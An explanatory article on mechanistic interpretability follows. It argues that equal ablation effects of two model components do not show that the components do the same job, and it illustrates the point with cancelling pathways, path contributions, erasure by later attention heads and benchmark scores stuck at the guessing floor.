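# When a Model's Combined Output Hides Differences Between Its Components

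## What equal ablation results are taken to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute and how their results combine into the network's output. One of its standard experiments is ablation, in which a researcher switches off one part of a trained model, runs the model again on the same inputs, and measures how much its performance changes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes ablation as a standard way to infer which parts of a language model are causally responsible for a behaviour, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls the complete removal of a part "a clear test of necessity".

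Suppose that removing part A of a model lowers its score by the same amount as removing part B. The experiment does not test the premises needed to conclude that A and B do the same job. Readers who draw that conclusion may also infer that one part is a spare for the other, or that an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour could work on either.

Equal scores are also common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early Google language model, and found that most contributed very little to performance. Those heads therefore had about the same ablation score, close to zero, but it does not follow that they all did the same thing.

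### Components and the sum they feed

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, which transforms the information at each position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a component as "a place where computation happens". For ablation, a component can be any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately, including a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or one of several parallel pathways.

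Each attention head and each MLP adds its output vector to a running sum, the residual stream, without overwriting earlier outputs. Later layers take that sum as their input. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the vectors for the input tokens plus the outputs of every head and MLP up to that point.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final sum in the residual stream by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. For a one-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives a token's logit as the projection of the residual stream onto that token's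 column. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, and each head contributes its own term.

Real transformers complicate this a little because they rescale the residual stream before using it. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, the rescaling roughly multiplies every contribution by one common factor. But an ablation changes the sum, so it can also change the factor for all the remaining components.

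A readout is the quantity the experimenter measures at the end, such as one token's logit, the difference between two logits, a probability, benchmark accuracy, or the output of a decoder applied to internal states. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most because, they argue, anything a component adds to the residual stream adds a corresponding amount to the logit difference.

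### What an ablation measures

All this fits into one line:

y = g(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here y is the readout, cᵢ is the vector that component i adds to the residual stream on a given input (the token vectors count as one of the terms), and g stands for everything between the final sum and the measured number: the rescaling, the projection, the softmax, the counting of right answers. To ablate component i, the researcher puts some replacement rᵢ in place of cᵢ. The ablation effect is the difference this makes:

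Δᵢ = g(c₁ + … + cᵢ + … + cₙ) − g(c₁ + … + rᵢ + … + cₙ)

The inference from equal effects largely works in an ideal case, where g is a projection onto a direction w, as the logit difference roughly is, and the replacement is zero. Then Δᵢ = w·cᵢ. If A and B have equal effects on every input, w·c_A always equals w·c_B, and a researcher could replace B's output with A's without changing the readout. But this holds only for that readout. In a residual stream with d dimensions, the ablation effect determines only one of the d numbers needed to specify each component's output. The two outputs may differ in all the remaining directions, and those differences could affect another readout, such as the logit of a different token.

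The formula also leaves something out. Later components take the running sum as input, so removing an early component changes what the later ones add. Writing cⱼ′ for the output of a later component j after the removal, the effect under the same linear readout becomes

Δᵢ = w·(cᵢ − rᵢ) + Σⱼ w·(cⱼ − cⱼ′)

The first term is the change that reaches the output directly. The others are changes that reach it through later components. A path effect is the part of the change carried along one path, and the net effect is the total, which is all the experiment measures. Descriptions of ablation can obscure this. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines the effect of an intervention with "all other causal factors" held constant, whereas Barez and colleagues describe letting the remaining computation proceed normally. Their description is more accurate for an ordinary ablation, because later components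 recompute their outputs from an altered input even though the researcher changes nothing else.

### What goes in the removed component's place

Zero ablation sets rᵢ to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is appealing because it looks like the component's absence.

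The choice can decide whether two components come out equal. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, works with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Take as the readout the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and imagine two components that later layers ignore. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, each adds 2 to the readout. On the Colosseum prompt, A still adds 2, while B subtracts 2. Ablating them on the Eiffel Tower prompt gives:

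| Replacement | Fall in readout when A is the target | Fall in readout when B is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 0 | 2 |
| Value from the Colosseum prompt | 0 | 4 |

A pushes towards "Paris" whatever the landmark, while B's push depends on the landmark. Zero ablation on this one prompt does not reveal this difference, but repeating it on the Colosseum prompt would, since the effects there are 2 for A and −2 for B.

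An ablation score also mixes two kinds of damage. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls them deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the input, and spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers misleading or incoherent information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under this replacement was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation.

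By their reasoning, the excess is entirely spoofing, because the constant that does the least damage carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. So for a typical component on this task, between two thirds and nine tenths of the usual score reflected the choice of replacement. The result comes from one small model and one narrow task, but it means that two components with the same score could differ considerably in how much of that score comes from deletion.

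An ablation can also fail to remove the intended component. In GPT-2, an attention block joins the outputs of its heads and then mixes them through a single matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang audited existing code that set a slice of the block's output to zero after this mixing, so it removed a blend of all the heads' outputs instead of one head's output. On a word-copying task, the effects it gave for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small barely correlated with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. If the faulty code had given two heads equal effects, that result would not have been evidence about either head.

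### Steering, and what a component offers to it

Ablation tests how a model behaves without a component's normal signal. Steering edits an internal state during a run to move the output in a chosen direction, for example by adding a vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes this as h ← h + αv, where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. In that paper, v is the model's average internal state over prompts that show the wanted behaviour minus the average over prompts that do not.

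Another way is to swap in a value from another input. *PatchLens* describes running the Colosseum prompt with one internal value taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value was enough to cause the shift. The operation is the same as in resample ablation, except that the researcher chooses the other input because it should move the model towards a particular answer.

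"Steerable information" is a working term for the content of a component that an edit can use to redirect the output. The amount in a component depends on the kind of edit. Adding the vector αv to the output of one head gives exactly the same residual stream as adding it to the output of another head in the same layer, so this kind of edit reveals no difference between the two heads, although a swap may reveal a large one.

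The effect of steering also depends on the size of the edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer, that as the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at larger values of α than other tokens do, a few keep becoming more probable, and the position of each peak depends on the context. The researchers checked these predictions on eleven language models. A component that looks easier to steer than another at one strength may look harder to steer at a higher one, or with a different target token. Anyone who claims that A and B hold equal steerable information therefore has to specify the edit, its size and the target.

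### The premises

Concluding from equal ablation effects that A and B do the same job, and then that an edit to either would work, requires four assumptions.

- Opposing path effects do not cancel. A component can raise the readout along one pathway and lower it along another, and the net effect is then small however strong the two path effects are.
- The score can register the differences that matter. An average discards how effects vary from input to input, and a score with a threshold ignores any change that stays on one side of it.
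- Other components do not respond to the removal. Later components receive an altered input and may make up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair, so the measured drop can understate what the component did in the intact model.
- Removal reveals what an edit could do. An ablation tries one replacement value, and an edit can try many others, some of which may move the output much further or in another direction.

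Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state assumptions of this kind but mostly do not. They read ten well-known papers and found none with a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. They chose the ten deliberately and used a single coder, so the count illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. They also report finding no such section in a larger sample of thirty papers, but the coders there worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where one could hardly appear.

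Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind experiments that replace internal values: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the replacement does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric reflects the property of interest. The second and third are close to two of the premises above. The list does not cover the step from removal to steering, which is a separate assumption. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically let researchers control the behaviour.

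### Importance, content, interchangeability

Part of the trouble is that people use the phrase "the same job" for at least three different claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the same problem in words such as "mechanism" and "circuit", which it says stand for different quantities in different papers.

Ablation most directly supports a claim of equal importance, meaning that removing A does as much damage as removing B with a given replacement, set of inputs and readout. Huang places such findings on a ladder of five claims, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability (a separate program can extract the information from the component's output), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. An ablation effect that exceeds those of suitable controls supports the third claim, intervention effect.

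In Huang's experiments, removing one of the five leading heads in GPT-2 small lowered the log-probability of the right word in the copying task by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But a larger rerun gave no good evidence that the damage was specific to copying (p = 0.274), and Huang declines to say that the five heads compute the copying.

Equal content is the claim that A and B carry the same information about the input. Components can be equally important without having equal content, as in a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda. In this circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer, which raises the logit for "Prize" when the two words occur together. Replacing the output of either component with its value on random words makes the completion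 fail, so by that test they are equally important. But the head carries one word of the input, while the neuron carries the answer. The reverse experiment, which starts from a run on random words, shows this difference: restoring the neuron's original output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone does not.

A and B are interchangeable if A's output could replace B's. Two heads might both carry the landmark's identity and still not be interchangeable, if they add it to the residual stream along different directions and the later layers that need it respond to only one of those directions. Conversely, two components with different content can be interchangeable for a readout that ignores the difference, as in the ideal case of the linear projection.

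Barez and colleagues list interchange interventions among the ways to verify a circuit. These interventions replace internal values computed on one input with those computed on another. To test whether components A and B are interchangeable, the researcher must also move values between the components, and must specify over which inputs, for which readouts and within what tolerance the result should stay the same. The full definition of functional equivalence uses these same terms.

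## Pathways whose effects cancel

Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots (thrombosis). Pregnancy can also cause them, and the pills make pregnancy less likely. In 1976 Germund Hesslow used this case to argue against theories that require a cause to make its effect more probable. If the pills prevent exactly as many clots as they cause, women who take them have the same rate of thrombosis as women who do not.

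Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, give the case a linear form. With Roman letters in place of their Greek ones, it is:

Z = aX

Y = bZ − cX, where c = ab

Let X be the dose, Z protection from pregnancy, and Y protection from thrombosis, so that the coefficients a, b and c are all positive. The dose raises Z, which raises Y, but the dose also lowers Y directly. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (ab − c)X, which is zero for every X because ab = c.

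If a = 2, b = 3 and c = 6, raising X from 0 to 1 raises Z by 2, which adds 6 to Y. The direct path from X to Y subtracts 6, so Y does not change.

Now add an inert variable W, which enters both equations with a coefficient of zero. Start with X = 1 and W = 1, so that Z = 2 and Y = 0, and edit each variable in turn:

| Edit | Y after editing X | Y after editing W |
|---|---|---|
| Set the variable to 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
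| Set it to 0 only on the direct route to Y | 6 | 0 |
| Set it to 0 only on the route through Z | −6 | 0 |

Ablating or steering the whole variable gives the same result for X and W, since even X = 100 leaves Y at zero. But an engineer who can edit one route at a time can use X, though not W, to move Y in either direction.

An earlier readout, at Z, would also separate X from W, because Z responds to X but not to W. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) prove a general version of this in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. In any causal graph without loops, a variable that directly affects anything has at least one effect that it reaches by a single route, so no second route can cancel that effect. A researcher who measures only the final output does not measure it.

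### Net effects and component effects

Whether the pills in Hesslow's case cause thrombosis depends on what "cause" means. In *A Tale of Two Effects*, Hitchcock (2001) argues that there is more than one concept of causation and distinguishes net effects from component effects. A component effect here is the effect along one path, not the effect of a network component such as an attention head. In the numerical example, the net effect is 0 and the component effects are 6 and −6. Hitchcock later argues in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) that there is no single causal relation for a theory to capture.

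A researcher could measure the pills' direct effect by studying women who cannot become pregnant, since the pills cannot protect them by preventing pregnancy. Similarly, in a neural network, a researcher could change one component's output while holding fixed the later component that carries the indirect effect.

In a linear system, a path's effect is the same whatever value the researcher holds the other paths at, and the path effects sum to the net effect. Neural networks are nonlinear. When one signal multiplies or gates another, a path's effect can depend on the signals in other paths, so effects measured one path at a time may not sum to the total. Describing a network by its paths therefore requires a rule for dividing the effects of these interactions among the paths.

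### Dividing an output among paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) propose one such rule in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. A path in their method is a sequence of units, one from each layer, from the input to the output. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image. The quantity to explain is Δy, the difference between the output on the real input x and the output on the baseline.
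2. Move the input in a straight line from the baseline to the real input: x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.
3. At each point on the line, use the chain rule to write the output's rate of change as a sum over paths. The term for one path is a product of derivatives: how fast its input unit changes with α, how fast the next unit changes with that one, and so on up to the output.
4. Integrate each path's term over the whole line.

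In symbols, the contribution of path p is

C_p = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (∂A₀/∂α) dα

where A₀ is the path's input unit, A₁ its unit in the next layer, and A_L the output y.

The contributions sum to Δy because integrating the output's rate of change along the line gives its total change. At every point that rate is the sum of the path terms, and the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. The same argument holds for any grouping that counts each path once. Adding up all the paths through a neuron gives the neuron's contribution, and the contributions of all the neurons in a layer again sum to Δy. Researchers can therefore compare cancellation among neurons with cancellation among paths on one scale. Liu and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to the earlier "influence paths" of Lu and colleagues (2020). Liu and colleagues add the guarantee that the contributions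 sum to Δy at every level of grouping, and a fast search for the strongest paths.

Their toy network computes d = a + b − ab. The inputs a and b each feed the output directly, and a hidden unit c = ab subtracts from it. If 2 stands for true and 0 for false, the network computes exclusive-or, so the output is 2 when exactly one input is 2, and 0 otherwise.

For the path from a through c to d, with a baseline of zero, the inputs at position α are αa and αb. The output falls by 1 for each unit of c, c rises by αb for each unit of the first input, and that input rises by a for each unit of α. The product of these three rates is −αab, and its integral from 0 to 1 is −ab/2. The path from b through c also contributes −ab/2, and the direct paths contribute a and b.

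When both inputs are 2, the output is 0. The table compares the path contributions with two versions of path patching, a method in which the researcher replaces the input to chosen paths. Here the replacement is the baseline value of zero.

| Path | Path contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
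| b → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | 4 |

Removing either path through c eliminates the whole product, so removing paths one at a time counts the product twice, while keeping one path at a time never counts it. The path contributions split the product evenly between the two paths, and only these contributions sum to the actual output. In this network, they equal the paths' Shapley values, which average the effect of a path over every combination of the others.

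Input a contributes 2 along one path and −2 along the other, so its total contribution is zero, and so is b's. Ablating a, by setting it to zero while b stays at 2, still raises the output from 0 to 2. The results differ because the contribution adds up small changes as both inputs grow together from the baseline, whereas ablation changes one input and holds the other fixed. Ablating a has no effect at a different point, a = b = 1, where the output is 1 with or without a because ablation removes both the direct path's +1 and the product's −1. Either method can therefore give zero for an active input, but not necessarily at the same points.

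### How much cancellation trained networks contain

Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked out a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active and mattered to the right answer on average, but whose activity correlated only weakly with its contribution. The neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", and it lowered that score on images of other digits.

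The neuron affects each output score through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths. Its contribution to the "3" score was small mostly because strong paths cancelled, rather than because all the paths were weak. On images of a 3, the positive paths and the negative paths to the "3" score had totals similar to those for the "9" and "8" scores, although the neuron's net contribution was large and positive for "9" and large and negative for "8". In the second layer, some neurons passed on little because their outgoing paths cancelled, and others because their paths were weak.

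The researchers checked these totals, which come from a formula, with direct edits. For each of the 100 combinations of image class and output score, they patched all the neuron's positive paths at once, then all its negative paths, then all 16,384. The changes in the output closely matched the totals. The neuron therefore behaves much like X in the pill example. Editing the whole neuron barely moves the "3" score on images of a 3, but editing only its positive paths moves it much further. Grey, white and average baseline images gave nearly the same positive and negative totals as a black one.

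The researchers chose that neuron for its odd behaviour, so it is not evidence of how common cancellation is. An appendix to the paper covers the whole first layer. For each neuron and each of the 100 combinations, the researchers divided the gross contribution (the sum of the sizes of all the parts) by the size of the net contribution, so a ratio of 1 means that nothing cancels. Over 12,400 cases, the ratio was roughly three times as large when they split a neuron's contribution into paths as when they split it into its 128 connections to the next layer. The distribution of ratios was almost the same for networks trained from three random starting points.

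Some of that increase is bound to happen. Splitting a sum into finer parts can never make the gross total smaller, because a connection's net contribution cannot be larger than the combined size of its paths. The measurement shows how large the increase is, and that neurons with the same net contribution differ widely in their gross contributions. It is therefore unsafe to infer similar pathways from similar net effects.

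In the same paper, Liu and colleagues fitted a network that imitates part of the eye to recordings from 36 mouse retinal ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so taking one channel from each layer gives 16 × 16 = 256 paths per cell. The gross contribution was a median of 6.2 times the net, ranging from 2.7 to 12.8 across cells, and inhibitory paths supplied 45% of the gross. In the cell studied most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active just as excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that inhibition sharpens the burst of firing instead of damping the cell all the time.

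The median factor rose to 8.2 when the baseline was a grey screen instead of an average image, so its exact value depends on the baseline, but the cancellation remained with every baseline tested. The result is more certain for the model than for the retina, because the model's predictions for the median cell had a correlation of only 0.42 with the averaged recordings, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

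The method does not yet work at this resolution on language models. In a 12-layer network, its search found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. But Liu and colleagues estimate that storing one set of derivatives between the units of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

The evidence for language models is coarser. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the score of the predicted token into the direct contributions of single MLP units and attention channels. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net. In the paper's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, the factor was twenty. The number of components that appear to matter therefore depends on how the total is calculated. In that model, 53 components carry 90% of a typical prediction if the total is the net,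 but 23,971 do if the total ignores signs.

The cancellation here is between components, so it differs in structure from the pill case, where it is between two routes out of one component. Oskin also did not find that the cancellation came from components that systematically suppress a rival token. He looked for components whose removal would make the model predict the rival token they were suppressing. Removing eight of the strongest candidates did this on only 8% to 26% of pairs, about the same rate as for any other token.

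### The objection from measure zero

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually rule out cases like the pills by assuming faithfulness, which means that whenever two variables are statistically independent, the causal graph separates them. The pill case violates this assumption because X and Y are independent even though two routes lead from one to the other. Marx and colleagues add that this violation cannot be detected from observational data. The same pattern of dependence would appear if pills and thrombosis did not affect each other and both influenced pregnancy.

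The usual defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation has probability zero. The possible values of a, b and c fill a three-dimensional space, and those that satisfy c = ab form a surface in it. A surface has no volume (it has measure zero), so three numbers drawn from a smooth probability distribution have no chance of landing on it. Marx and colleagues cite Meek's 1995 proof of the general result for two standard classes of causal model. If this result carried over to neural networks, a researcher who found no effect from ablating a component could ignore exact cancellation between strong paths.

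Cancellation does not have to be exact to mislead. If c is 5.9 in the pill example, the net effect is 0.1, while the path effects are 6 and −5.9. If X and the unexplained variation in Y both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of the net effect from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to tell 0.1 from zero. A larger sample would solve the problem in this case, but Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that at any finite sample size, the net effect can be too close to zero to distinguish from it.

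Near-cancellation also occupies a nonzero share of the parameter space. If a, b and c are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the net effect falls within 0.05 of zero in about 5% of draws. In about 2% of all draws, the net effect is that small even though the effect through Z is larger than 0.25 in magnitude, at least five times the tolerance. With more variables, more combinations of paths can nearly cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Uhler and others that the regions of violation then wind through the parameter space much like a space-filling curve.

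This answer applies only partly to neural networks. A researcher can run a trained model twice on the same input without sampling noise, so an effect of 0.1 on that input will normally be measured as 0.1. Near-cancellation becomes a problem when the researcher treats all effects below some tolerance as equal, or estimates an average effect from a limited set of inputs. The volume calculation also assumes random coefficients, so it can't be used to estimate how often near-cancellation occurs in a trained network.

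Some causal discovery methods also rule out near-cancellation. Soares and colleagues describe a proposal by Zhang and Spirtes that assumes a direct effect is no larger than a fixed multiple of the observed association. Soares and colleagues replace the fixed multiple with a bound learned from earlier randomised trials on similar problems. A similar approach for neural networks would measure how strongly paths cancel in models of the same kind before treating a small net effect as evidence that the path effects are small.

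The second answer is that the coefficients are not random draws. Mazaheri and colleagues argue that cancellation arises by design in engineered and evolved systems. In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B. When something suppresses A, the route through B compensates, so C stays stable. Liu and colleagues describe another case, in which the retina uses cancellation to enhance edges. Inhibition through parallel pathways cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform, which leaves a response mainly at the edges.

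Training can produce the same balance, even though a random draw of a, b and c would almost never satisfy c = ab. If the task penalises any dependence of Y on X, so that training reduces (ab − c)², the minima are exactly the points where c = ab. For example, if a and b stay at 2 and 3, training moves c to 6.

But this applies only where the task rewards an output that ignores X, and gives no reason to expect cancellation in a component whose influence would lower the training loss. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would tend to shrink both routes unless they were useful for some other output. The biological cases show that selection can balance opposing signals, but not how often language model training does.

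Heavy cancellation can arise by chance, so it does not prove that anything balanced the paths. If 16,384 paths had equal strength and random signs, their net effect would typically be about 128 times the strength of one path, and their gross effect, which ignores sign, would be about 128 times the net. To show that one signal opposes another, a researcher has to change one and see whether the other responds.

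### Erasure and direct logit attribution

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test on an attention head in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They were following up on Elhage and colleagues (2021), who speculated that some components might free up space in the residual stream by clearing out what earlier ones wrote, because a transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. In what Janiak and colleagues call erasure, one component writes to the residual stream, others read what it wrote, and a later component reads it too and adds a negative copy.

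The projection ratio (a·b)/‖b‖² measures how much of a head's output b remains in the residual stream a at a later point in the model. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present along its own direction, and 0 means none of it is. For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third layer. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output.

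The researchers then subtracted the early head's output from what the later heads read as values, the content that an attention head copies forward, and left it in place everywhere else. This raised the ratio after that layer from 0.12 to 0.91. The later heads had therefore been responding to the early head's signal, not opposing it through a coincidence of fixed weights.

Direct logit attribution, a common way to score components without ablating them, does not account for erasure. It multiplies a component's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, skipping all the layers in between. For a linear readout with direction w, this gives only w·cᵢ, the direct term of the zero-ablation effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that measuring the indirect effects requires other methods, such as causal interventions.

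Janiak and colleagues compared GELU-4L's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples. The early head's direct contribution to the difference between the two tokens' scores correlated negatively with the contribution of the heads that erase its output (r = −0.702). On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the contribution that direct logit attribution assigned to the early head.

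The researchers also wrote prompts on which direct logit attribution would give misleading results. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method gives the early head a substantial share of the credit. Yet when the researchers replaced that head's input with unrelated text, its score for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. The same replacement sharply changed the scores of four other heads to which the method gave high credit. This test alone does not establish that the early head's push fails to reach the output, because a head that favours "bottom" in every context would also have an unchanging score, but the erasure measurements do provide evidence for it.

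Like X in the pill example, the early head has two opposing effects. Its direct path raises the score for "bottom", and its path through the later heads lowers it. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect, while ablation measures the net effect, so the same head can look important by one method and unimportant by the other. The head may also affect the output through components that read its signal before the later heads erase it, which is why Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. They studied only one head in one small model.

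Later work suggests that the problem is worse for early layers. In Oskin's main model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the final readout, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the model. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores heads by their direct path, warns that if a later head cancels an earlier one's output, the score can have the opposite sign to the head's true effect. A head can also get no credit because its output points towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

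Gradients are another substitute for ablation that takes little compute, but they combine direct and indirect effects in a single number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates the two by controlling how gradients flow backwards through the network, so that its scores reflect direct effects, including those that skip several layers.

Even when a researcher isolates one path, a zero effect can have more than one explanation. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports an experiment on two-layer transformers trained to sort. The researchers let the first MLP read the output of the first attention layer, then deleted that output from the residual stream so that no later component could read it directly. Most of the models still sorted correctly, with at least five exceptions. In the models that still sorted, the deletion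 did little harm because the MLP's output already contained the information that the rest of the model needed, not because an opposing path had cancelled the attention layer's signal.

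## Averages and scores that cannot register a difference

Ablating either of two different components can change a measurement by the same amount even when no pathways cancel, because the measurement may discard whatever distinguishes them. Suppose a network's output is y = a + b, where a is 1 on every input, and b is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half. The mean output is 2, and setting either component to zero lowers it to 1.

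| Edit | Change in y where b = 0 | Change in y where b = 2 | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a to 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Set b to 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Give a its value from an input of the other kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give b its value from an input of the other kind | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The two zero ablations have the same mean effect, but their effects differ on every input. Swapping a changes nothing, because a has only one value, while swapping b moves y by 2. If the researcher keeps the signs, the average change is 0 for both. Averaging the sizes of the changes instead gives 0 for a and 2 for b.

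If the readout is linear and later components do not respond to the ablation, the mean effect of zero-ablating component i is the mean of w·cᵢ over the test inputs. Two components with the same mean therefore get the same score, whether their outputs are constant, vary at random or follow the input exactly. In the example, b carries one bit of information about the input and a carries none, so an edit that swaps in values from other inputs works only on b. An edit that adds 2 to a component's output works equally well on both.

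An average over different kinds of text can also hide a difference. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5, a hybrid language model that combines attention, which gives direct access to each earlier token, with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. They removed each kind of layer and measured the rise in loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token. On questions that require retrieving an answer from a supplied text, the loss rose by 5.3 without attention and by 1.5 without the recurrent layers. On books, it rose by 1.3 without attention and by 3.7 without the recurrent layers.

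The average over both kinds of text therefore depends on their proportions. If 39% of the test examples were retrieval questions and 61% were book passages, each removal would raise the average loss by about 2.85, so the two kinds of layer would appear equally important.

### A match at the floor

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a near-exact tie in Falcon-H1-0.5B, a small hybrid model with 36 blocks. Each block runs an attention path and a state-space path (a kind of recurrent path) in parallel and adds both outputs to the residual stream. They set one path's output to zero in all 36 blocks and left the other path and the MLPs in place. They also tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 layers of linear attention (a recurrent type) and 6 of full attention, by skipping every layer of one kind.

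| Model and condition | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1, intact | .568 | .736 | .512 | .400 | .223 | 5.6 |
| Without state-space path | .224 | .211 | .265 | .030 | .263 | 295 |
| Without attention | .228 | .214 | .369 | .000 | .227 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5, intact | .489 | .742 | .516 | .350 | .285 | 7.6 |
| Without linear attention | .250 | .261 | .268 | .000 | .230 | 268,337 |
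| Without full attention | .214 | .227 | .341 | .000 | .267 | 625 |

The first five columns show the share of correct answers on tests of academic knowledge, science, everyday common sense, school mathematics and resistance to common falsehoods. Perplexity, measured here on Wikipedia text, is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

In Falcon-H1, the two ablations differ by 8 questions out of 2,000 on MMLU and by one question out of 299 on ARC-Challenge. But MMLU offers four answers per question, so guessing scores about .25, and further damage to a model that is already guessing can hardly lower its score. Before ablation the model scored .568, so dropping to the guessing level would lower its score by about .318. The two ablations lowered it by .344 and .340. Each was therefore enough to reduce the model to guessing, and the scores do not measure any damage beyond that.

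The random controls support this reading. Borobia and colleagues removed 36 of Falcon-H1's 72 paths at random, three times, and the average score across the five benchmarks was .203, with a standard deviation of .012. The average was .198 without the state-space path and .208 without attention, calculated from the scores in the table. A model that scores .25 on the four multiple-choice tests and zero on GSM8K averages .20. Many kinds of heavy damage produce that average, so the similar scores are not evidence that these two paths have anything special in common.

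HellaSwag also offers four choices, but on it only the model without the state-space path fell close to the .25 expected from guessing. It scored .265, compared with .369 for the other model, a gap of about seven standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples of 2,000 questions. Because the lower score is near chance, the gap may understate how much more that model was damaged.

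A tie well above the floor is better evidence that two components are similar than a tie at the floor, but only on the measure used. When the researchers removed one path from only the middle third of the blocks, the MMLU score was .454 without the state-space path and .441 without attention, a difference within sampling error. But on GSM8K, the model without the state-space path solved 14 of 50 problems, while the model without attention solved none.

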